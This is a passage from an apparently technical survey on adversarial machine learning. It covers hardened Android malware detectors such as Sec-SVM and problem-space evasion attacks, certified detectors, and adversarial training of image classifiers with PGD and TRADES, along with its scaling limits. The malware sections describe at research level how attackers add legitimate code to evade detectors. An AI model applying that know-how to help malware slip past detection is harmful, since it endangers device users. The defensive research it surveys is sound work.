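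Malware authors want to change as few features as possible, because each change risks breaking the app. The matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues' version, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective and puts limits on every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\text{lb}}_k\le w_k\le w^{\text{ub}}_k$$

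No single feature can now move the score by more than its limit. The developer can also set different limits for different features, such as tighter ones for features that are easy to fake, although the experiments used the same pair of limits for all features.

Training uses stochastic gradient descent with one extra operation. At each step, the program picks a small random sample of apps and moves the weights in a direction that lowers the objective on that sample. The extra operation then resets any weight that has passed a limit to that limit. Training stops when the objective barely changes. The problem is still convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and the extra operation adds almost no computation.

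Choosing the limits takes more work. Demontis and colleagues tried nine pairs, simulated attacks on each resulting classifier, and picked the pair with the highest sum of ordinary detection rate and 0.01 times the average detection rate under attack. The factor was small so that they gave up little ordinary accuracy for security.

Their data contained 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs they trained on 30,000 apps, gave the simulated attacker a separate 30,000, and tested on the rest. They kept 10,000 of more than a million features. The tests covered five scenarios:

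- **No attack.** The malware is unaltered.
- **Obfuscation.** A commercial tool, DexGuard, disguises the code without aiming at any particular detector.
- **Mimicry.** The attacker knows the features and makes the malware's features resemble those of legitimate apps.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attack is gray-box, with a stand-in trained on the separate 30,000 apps.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attack is white-box.

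In the last three, the attacker could add any feature and, in some tests, could also remove features from the code. The attacker could never remove features from the manifest, because the app needs what it declares there.

All detection rates are at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate apps. Without an attack, the best detector was MCS-SVM, an earlier method that averages many SVMs trained on random parts of the data. It caught more than 96% of malware, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM caught slightly less. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but needed to change fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, though the ratio of these two figures is 7.5. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in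 MCS-SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

The obfuscation tool had little effect, and detection stayed at 90% or more. Mimicry needed more changes to evade detection than the attacks based on better knowledge of the classifier. With enough changes, however, the malware's features became nearly the same as those of legitimate apps, and no classifier using these features could tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues also trained a version on manifest features alone, because attackers cannot remove those, but it caught much less malware even without an attack.

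A detector with evenly spread weights has to keep many features, some of them redundant. A sparse model, with most weights at zero, is smaller and easier to explain but also easier to evade. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes a penalty based on an octagonal norm, which mixes the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms so that a developer can choose a balance between sparse and even weights.

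### The case against earlier secure learners

Demontis and colleagues presented Sec-SVM as more efficient on large datasets than earlier secure learners, such as the Nash prediction game and training against deleted features. They ruled out non-linear classifiers that take a lot of computation to train, because a detector for phones has to be lightweight. They also pointed out that earlier ways of evening out the weights, including MCS-SVM, were heuristics with only an intuitive justification.

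Biggio and colleagues had already argued that realistic constraints on attackers are too complex for the existing game models. They also criticised most earlier work for letting the attacker change any feature freely as long as the total change stays within a limit. In a PDF file, however, adding one piece of content can change several features together.

The complaint about heavy computation applies to the game-based filters, which can take far longer to train than ordinary ones, but it applies less to MCS-SVM, which is as fast as a single linear classifier once trained. MCS-SVM was also the only earlier secure learner in the experiments, so they provide no evidence that Sec-SVM is harder to evade than the game-based filters. Sec-SVM also has the fault that Biggio and colleagues described, because it measures the attacker's effort by counting features as if each one needed a separate change.

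### Changing a program is not the same as changing its features

An attacker has to edit the app itself, and nobody can reliably turn a list of features back into an app. Many different apps have the same features, and some lists of features belong to no working app at all. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for a realistic attack:

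- the attacker has a way to make the change automatically
- the program still does what it did before
- it looks genuine to a person who inspects it
- the change survives routine processing, such as the removal of unused code

These conditions rule out many attacks that seem possible in theory. But code that adds one feature usually adds others too. If those features are also common in legitimate apps, a single edit lowers the score far more than changing one feature would. With a limit of 0.25 on each weight, a block of code that adds 20 features can lower the score by up to 5.

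Pierazzi and colleagues tested attacks under these conditions on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could only add code. Every malicious app they managed to alter got past both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which their program-analysis software failed. They checked that altered apps still installed and started, but did not test every function.

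Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading the ordinary SVM, as its designers intended, but the altered apps were similar in size and complexity. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting feature changes overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is.

Their results also suggest that even weights cause a larger loss in detection. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330, or 90%, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%. They had chosen Sec-SVM's limits so that it would lose no more than 2% in AUC, the chance that a random malicious app scores higher than a random legitimate one. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can fall only slightly even when detection drops sharply at the threshold in use.

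One alternative is to forbid negative weights, so that adding code can never make an app look safer. In Sec-SVM this would mean setting the lower limit on weights to zero. Pierazzi and colleagues cite earlier work on Windows malware in which such a monotonic detector had many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average. Choosing features that attackers cannot easily change also took considerable manual work.

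### Recent tests of hardened detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven Android detectors, including both SVMs, on apps from 2021 to 2024. Their attack program learns by trial and error which pieces of legitimate code to add. It trains on a stand-in detector and can query the real one at most twenty times per app, receiving only its verdicts. When the stand-in was the same type as the target, 99.1% of malware evaded the ordinary SVM and 98.2% evaded Sec-SVM.

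Random additions succeeded less often, evading the ordinary SVM 74.2% of the time and Sec-SVM 54.3% of the time. Spreading weights evenly therefore gives some protection against an unskilled attacker but almost none against a skilled one.

McFadden and colleagues then used adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack with full access to the detector, added the apps that evaded detection to the training data, and retrained the detector. The table gives the share of malware that evaded each detector afterwards, again under attacks with full access. The F-measure, here out of 100, is for unaltered apps in the first month after training.

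| Detector | Evasion after training | F-measure before | F-measure after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SVM | 9.8% | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 78.7 | 60.8 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Mean of all seven | 9.9% | 80.4 | 74.8 |

Under a different attack, not seen in training, the mean was 16.3%. This is a much larger gain than Sec-SVM's weight limits gave, but the linear detectors performed much worse in exchange. The neural network performed no worse, perhaps because it can learn exceptions that a single set of weights cannot express.

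The protection depended on knowing which changes the attacker could make. In another experiment, the researchers trained the detectors against only half of the available code pieces. Evasion averaged 8.7% when the attacker was limited to the same half and 91.3% when the attacker could use all of them. A real developer cannot list every piece of code an attacker might add, so the 91.3% figure may be more realistic.

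Malware also changes over the years, so detectors need retraining on new apps. Ordinary retraining raised the evasion rate of adversarially trained detectors to 19.4%. Adding freshly generated attacks at each update lowered it to 0.6%, with little loss of accuracy. That figure is probably too low, because the attacks in this test stayed fixed while the detectors changed. Detectors with adversarial training alone had an evasion rate of 0.1% against fixed attacks, but 9.9% when the researchers trained a new attack on them.

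Such comparisons now have a shared benchmark, a competition that the European research network ELSA organised at a 2025 security conference. It tested detectors on altered features, altered apps and changes over time. *DeepTrust* (2025), a detector that classifies each app in several steps, beat the next-best competitor by up to 266% on altered features and up to 217% on altered apps, with fewer than 1% false alarms. These gains are relative, so a rise in detection from 15% to 55% would count as a gain of about 267%. The paper attributes the result partly to hindering the attacker's step-by-step search. Many image defences that worked this way later failed against adaptive attacks, so DeepTrust needs to be tested against them too.

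### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within some budget alters its answer. The usual budgets for images make little sense for programs, where changing one byte by a small amount can matter as much as replacing it. The common approach is to classify many incomplete copies of a file and take a vote. (Later sections cover the version for images, which adds Gaussian noise.)

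One way to make incomplete copies is to split the file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 detector called DRSM that does this. Suppose a detector cuts a file into 12 equal windows, classifies each separately, and gets 9 votes for malware. An attacker who overwrites one unbroken stretch no longer than a window can change at most two windows. Even if both votes switch, malware still wins 7 to 5. If only 8 windows had voted for malware, the same attack could force a tie. The proof covers only one stretch of overwritten bytes. Many small edits could reach every window, and inserting a byte near the start would shift the contents of every later window.

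Random deletion can handle insertions. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, build on a method that deletes each element of a sequence with probability ψ and takes the most common answer over many such copies. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability ψ^r the deletion removes all of them, and what is left is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. In the worst case every other copy votes the wrong way, so if a share p of copies voted correctly before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

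$$p-1+\psi^{\,r}$$

A two-class detector is safe while the guaranteed share of correct votes stays above one half. If the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes from each copy of a file and every copy votes correctly, the guarantee covers up to 138 replaced bytes. That is little protection against an attacker who can add whole blocks of code, and the classifier sees only one byte in 200 of each copy. Deleting 99% would halve the guarantee, to 68 bytes.

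A fixed deletion rate also works poorly for some inputs, because longer sequences can lose a larger share of their elements and still be recognisable. Huang and colleagues therefore vary the rate with length, which complicates the proof because the attacker can also change the length. They tested this on text, so its value for malware, where file sizes vary widely, is still unknown.

Giri and colleagues apply voting to features of Windows programs instead of bytes. They divide 2,381 features into groups of about 50 and make 50 altered copies of each file's features. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The detector classifies every copy and takes a vote, which multiplies the work per file by 50. They report that this detector is better than an unprotected one at resisting software that rewrites a program's code without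 changing what the program does.

Their guarantee is harder to accept because the usual proof for voting assumes that every copy in which the attacker's change is visible may vote the wrong way. Here a changed group stays visible in 80% of the copies, so by that reasoning one changed group could overturn even a unanimous vote. The noise does not solve this, because it leaves most of the visible features as the attacker set them. The detector would have to delete more than half of the groups in each copy for the proof to cover even one changed group.

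## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Unlike a linear malware detector, a deep image network has no formula for the worst change to its input, so adversarial training attacks every batch of images and trains the network on the altered images. On the standard benchmark, CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from 44% to 74% since 2017, mostly because of more training images and computation.

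### One step of training

Ordinary training updates the weights on one small batch of images at a time. Mądry and colleagues put an attack in front of each update:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run several steps of PGD on the images while the weights stay fixed.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels.
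4. Update the weights and discard the attacked images.

After each update to the network, adversarial training runs a new attack against the updated network to perturb the next batch of images. One random starting point per image is enough for each attack, because each image is used many times during training, with a new starting point each time.

The third step holds the attack fixed when computing the gradient, even though changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, since common network layers are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

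The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training had made them accurate. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network ten times wider than the usual one against a seven-step attack. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images, 50.0% of images under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

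### What a step costs

Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, as an ordinary training update does. Ten attack steps plus the update itself therefore take roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and seven steps take roughly eight times as much.

Counting passes slightly overstates the computation that adversarial training requires. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the values passing through the network. An attack does not need gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes about as much as one forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, an ordinary update takes 3. Ten attack steps take 20 units and the update takes 3, for a total of 23, or 7.7 times the ordinary amount. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law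 and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of count for TRADES, the variant described next, and reports 27 units, or nine times the ordinary amount.

The extra computation that adversarial training requires is manageable for a small network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack in about six hours on one data-centre GPU. For large networks, the extra computation is a serious obstacle, so researchers have tried single-step attacks, although training with those can suddenly fail.

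### TRADES

A network can mislabel an attacked image either because it already mislabeled the original or because the attack changed its correct answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the first natural error and the second boundary error, because images of the second kind lie close to the boundary between two classes. If a network mislabels 15 of 100 unaltered images and an attack can change its answer on 30 of the others, its robust error, the sum of the two, is 45%.

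Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's prediction from the one it gives for the unaltered image. Only the first term uses the true label y, so the second is small whenever no attack can change the prediction much, even if that prediction is wrong.

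The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the two predictions are identical at the image itself, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight when training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

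| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase in the weight is worthwhile, since it raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. The last increase adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed at any weight, probably because the task is easier.

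With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under the 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Much of this lead came from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the published TRADES result relied on a network saved partway through training. When they did the same with plain PGD training, robust accuracy was 56.8%, about the same as for TRADES. They picked the saved network by its score on the test images, which slightly inflates the results for both methods. TRADES still gives developers a weight to adjust, and because its second term needs no labels, they can also use unlabelled images for it.

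### Progress on CIFAR-10

Different papers use different attacks, so the fairest comparison comes from RobustBench, which tests every network with AutoAttack. The two highest scores in the table below belong to networks trained mostly on synthetic images, one by Wang, Pang and colleagues in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and the other by Bartoldson and colleagues. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network.

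| Training | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues (early stopping) | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
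| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The perturbation limit for the TRADES network was slightly smaller, about 7.9/255. Progress on networks trained without extra images nearly stopped after 2020. The best RobustBench entry trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%.

Wang and colleagues generated their images with a diffusion model, a program that produces a picture by removing random noise step by step. Earlier researchers had also used diffusion models and had reached 66.1% with 100 million images by 2021. Wang and colleagues kept nearly the same training procedure, switched to a newer diffusion model, and gained 4.6 points with half as many images.

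The quality of the generated images matters a great deal. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. A smaller network reached 57.8% with a million images of very poor quality (FID 35.5) and 63.4% with a million good ones (FID 1.8).

Extra images add little unless the network is also larger and trained for longer. For that smaller network, with the length of training fixed, going from 500,000 to 50 million images added less than 2 points. For the WideResNet-70-16, going from 1 million to 50 million added 5 points, but Wang and colleagues also trained it for five times as long.

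It is surprising that generated images help, because the generator was trained on only the same 50,000 photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly, which makes them useful for training. Another possible reason is that a network cannot easily memorise tens of millions of images. Their experiments show clearly that generated images help, but give weaker evidence about why.

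Smaller choices also add up. Raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 gained 1.6 points. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, gained another half point. A developer who copies the main idea but not these settings will probably get a worse network.

Bartoldson and colleagues used three generators to make 300 million images and trained on 500 million samples from them, mixing in one real photograph for every seven generated images. They chose the network's size with a formula described below. In April 2026 their network still ranked first on RobustBench, which had no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024. Either progress on this test has slowed or researchers have lost interest in submitting to it.

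### How an adaptive attack corrected a score

For a while, a different network, modified with Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse, seemed to be ahead. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training without changing its weights. Each channel in a network is a set of values that measure how strongly the same pattern appears at different places in the image. MeanSparse calculates each channel's average over the training images. When the network later runs, MeanSparse replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small departures from the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

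The method needs only one pass through the training images, which takes less than two minutes for CIFAR-10. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.05 points.

But the change also flattens the network's response near each average, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this and ran two more checks on a smaller network. First, they tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and it also had less success after the change. Then they designed an adaptive attack that tried to avoid altering the flattened values. It lowered robust accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point compared with ordinary PGD.

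Neither check was strong enough. RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 73.10% for the network modified with MeanSparse, under an attack that substitutes a usable gradient for the missing one. Athalye and colleagues used this technique against other defences in 2018. MeanSparse had appeared to raise the network's accuracy by 1.57 points, but under this attack the modified network scored 0.61 points below the unmodified one. A second network's score with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, which is also below its 71.07% without MeanSparse.

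The Square Attack results were falsely reassuring because Square Attack was the weaker attack even before the small network was changed. It left 57% of images correctly classified, while the gradient attack left 49%. A defence can make a weak attack less successful without changing worst-case accuracy.

RobustBench shows both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that developers do not just tune their defences to AutoAttack. The system worked here only because somebody ran the better attack. The figures for the networks in the table above come from AutoAttack alone, so they could fall too.

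### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take this method. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images each, using seven levels of image quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss L on attacked test images. With their fitted values it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

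N is the number of weights in the network, from 6 million to 316 million in the experiments, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a bigger network nor more images can reduce it. The formula predicted the loss well for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit.

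The straight line 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L converts the loss L into robust accuracy and fits the study's networks closely. For a network with 267 million weights, 100 million training images and the study's best generator (FID 1.65), the three terms of the loss are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They total 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%. Scale cannot reduce the 0.56 term, which makes up about three quarters of the loss.

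If the network and the training set both grew without limit, the loss with the best generator would fall to 0.56 and accuracy would level off at about 84%. With perfect images (FID 0), the loss would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%, which is the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

Researchers estimate that training a classifier to match human performance on these images, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 leading GPUs of 2024. In their setting, training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, and their best network needed more than 10²¹.

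The formula is more useful for deciding how to use a realistic amount of computation. According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation allows a network about 3 times larger and about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training run. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more, and needs less than a third of the computation to run.

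The ceiling is less reliable than this advice because it is an extrapolation about nine orders of magnitude beyond any experiment, based on one family of networks and one dataset. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments gives a minimum loss of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both formulas also assume the current training method, and a better method could have a different limit.

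### Images that no longer show their label

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Croce and colleagues chose the budget of 8/255 assuming that changes this small don't alter an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image, and the three people also said whether they felt confident.

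The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. Some were blurs with no recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise, but an attack on a robust network often has to change what the picture seems to show.

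Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly, which is close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement between the two figures is limited evidence, because the estimate for people assumes that they would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly, and because the attack was aimed at the network rather than at people. The sample was also very small, with only three people, all members of the research team. The invalid images are harder to dismiss, and they mean that a perfect score on this test is neither possible nor desirable. To get one, a network would have to keep answering "horse" even when the attack had made the picture look like a deer.

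### Vision transformers and ImageNet

All the leading CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any of them. The best transformer on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an XCiT-L12 from 2022, has a clean accuracy of 91.73% and a robust accuracy of 57.58%, which is 16 points behind the leader. This gap is weak evidence about transformers in general, because nobody on the list has trained one with hundreds of millions of generated images.

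On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, transformers do much better. In 2024 Amini and colleagues reported that the most robust ImageNet network was Swin-L, a transformer, with 59.56% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 78.92% clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, was close behind in the RobustBench ranking. MeanSparse raised Swin-L's AutoAttack score to 62.12%, but this score may later fall, as some CIFAR-10 scores did. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet budget is half as large.

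### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary deep networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or at least holds steady. In adversarial training, robust accuracy can fall if training goes on too long. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%. The loss on attacked training images was still going down, so the network was getting better at resisting attacks on the particular images it had seen, but this did not carry over to new ones.

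On every dataset tested, robust accuracy peaked during training and then fell. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training, though the final figure varied a lot. Robust accuracy declined in networks trained with TRADES too. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the accuracy curve but did not prevent the decline, and it reduced peak accuracy.

The simplest way to reduce overfitting is early stopping. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them regularly during training, and keeps the version of the network that classifies them most accurately under attack. Rice and colleagues tried several other standard methods, including penalties on large weights and random alterations to the training images, and none did better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network, but results fluctuated during training.

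Training on generated images has since proved a better remedy. Wang and colleagues trained the same network with different numbers of generated images and compared its best and final robust accuracy in each case.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
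| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |

With 500,000 or more images, the decline disappears and longer training helps again. This supports the common view that robust overfitting comes from having too few images, although researchers still debate the cause.

Generated images stop the network from getting worse, but it still resists attacks far better on its training photographs than on new ones. Amini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10's training and test photographs to test a WideResNet-70-16 that had been trained with generated images. The network correctly labelled 94.7% of the attacked training photographs but only 73.5% of the attacked test photographs.

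### The loss of clean accuracy

Ordinary training gives an accuracy of about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Mądry and colleagues' network scored about 8 points lower and the leading TRADES network about 10 points lower, so the TRADES network made roughly three times as many mistakes as an ordinary one. This is a serious drawback for most users, since most images that a classifier receives have not been attacked. According to some theories, part of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable.

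In practice, more data has removed most of the loss in clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, about a point below that of an ordinary network. Generated images also reduce the trade-off involved in choosing the TRADES weight. When Wang and colleagues used a million of them, raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0. Raising it further lowered both.

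A developer who needs the last point of clean accuracy can combine an accurate network with a robust one. RobustBench lists two such mixtures from 2024, one with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, the other with 95.23% and 68.06%. They match an ordinary network on unaltered images but are a few points less robust than the leading model. The classifier must run both networks on every image, and the combination is more complicated to attack and harder to test properly.

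### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training gives some protection against changes slightly larger than those used in training, but the protection fades quickly as the changes grow. Amini and colleagues trained an 18-layer network against changes of up to 8/255 and attacked it with changes of other maximum sizes.

| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| none | 84.6% |
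| 4/255 | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | 12.0% |

At twice the training budget, the attacker succeeds on nearly every image. The human study's results at 8/255 suggest that some images attacked at 16/255 may no longer show their label, but probably too few to explain such a steep fall in accuracy. The decline is not always gradual. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits held up well until just past its training budget and then failed abruptly.

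Training against changes measured in one norm protects only partly against changes measured in another. The same 18-layer network, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, had a robust accuracy of 60.0% against ℓ2 changes of up to 128/255. Rice and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes of up to that size and reached 71.6%, but their test attack was weaker, so the true difference is probably smaller.

Image changes that no norm describes well are a further problem for adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs. Six volunteers labelled more than 93% of images correctly even with the strongest pattern. The researchers then trained networks further on a mixture of plain and patterned photographs. The networks learned to cope with new arrangements of shapes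 but not with new colours. This was a mild test of unfamiliar changes, because the networks had already seen patterns during training.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing networks against patterns, noise, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. The rate at which these alterations fooled a network fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the network and about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Larger networks tend to be trained on more images, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. The best network, DINOv2-G, had been trained on carefully selected images without labels, and the alterations fooled it 10.3% of the time. None of the alterations used the network's gradients, so the result is not evidence that DINOv2-G would withstand PGD.

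The most direct remedy is to train against every kind of change that matters. Rice and colleagues cite earlier work that trains against several norms at once. Each added kind of change requires more computation. By a simple count of passes through the network, running two ten-step attacks on every image and then updating once on the attacked copies takes more than twenty times the computation of ordinary training. Developers also have to know in advance which changes to train against, as McFadden and colleagues found with Android malware.

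## Cheaper adversarial training and its sudden failures

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into running a multi-step attack on every batch of images. Researchers mainly avoid this by using the same gradient for the attack and the weight update, or by attacking each image with a single step. Either method brings the computation close to that of ordinary training, but single-step training sometimes produces a network that almost any multi-step attack can fool.

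### One gradient for the attack and the update

The backward pass for a weight update can also produce the gradient an attack needs, with little extra computation, if it continues one layer further to the image. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses one pass for both. The method trains on each batch m times in a row, and each time it updates the weights and moves the images one step in a direction that increases the loss, within the budget. It divides the number of passes through the dataset by m, so the total number of updates stays the same.

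On CIFAR-10, this method took 785 minutes with each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.5%. Repeating batches more times lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

The saving mattered most for ImageNet, where an earlier group had used 128 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on one workstation with four P100 GPUs in under 50 hours. It classified 43% of images correctly under PGD at a budget of 2/255. At 4/255 it classified 31.8% correctly, compared with 36.3% for a network trained with two-step PGD, which took about 3.5 times as long to train. A 152-layer network trained with the free method nearly matched the 36.3%, but its longer training used up more than half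 of the time saved.

### One step from a random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single PGD step of size ε from the original image. Researchers had long dismissed it for training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work by starting from a random point within ε of the image, taking one step of 1.25ε, and clipping the result back to within ε. Each update needs two backward passes, so training takes about twice as much computation as usual.

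Wong and colleagues reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, and 43% on ImageNet for perturbations of up to 2/255 after 12 hours. Much of this speed came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes through the data, both of which speed up every method.

| CIFAR-10 training | Published time (minutes) | Time with the same speed-ups | PGD accuracy with speed-ups |
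|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven-step PGD | 4,966 | 69 | 50.7% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 21 | 46.2% |
| Single step, random start | – | 12 | 46.1% |

The fair comparison is therefore 12 minutes against 69, with a loss of more than four points of robust accuracy.

AutoAttack later lowered the scores of both faster methods. RobustBench lists 41.47% for the free network and 43.21% for the single-step one, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the single-step network is a PreActResNet-18, which is much smaller than the WideResNet-34-10 used for the other two.

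### Catastrophic overfitting

When Wong and colleagues started the single step at the image itself, the network classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but none of those attacked with PGD. The same happened when they used a random start and a step of 2ε. They called this catastrophic overfitting, and it is much more abrupt than the robust overfitting described in the previous section.

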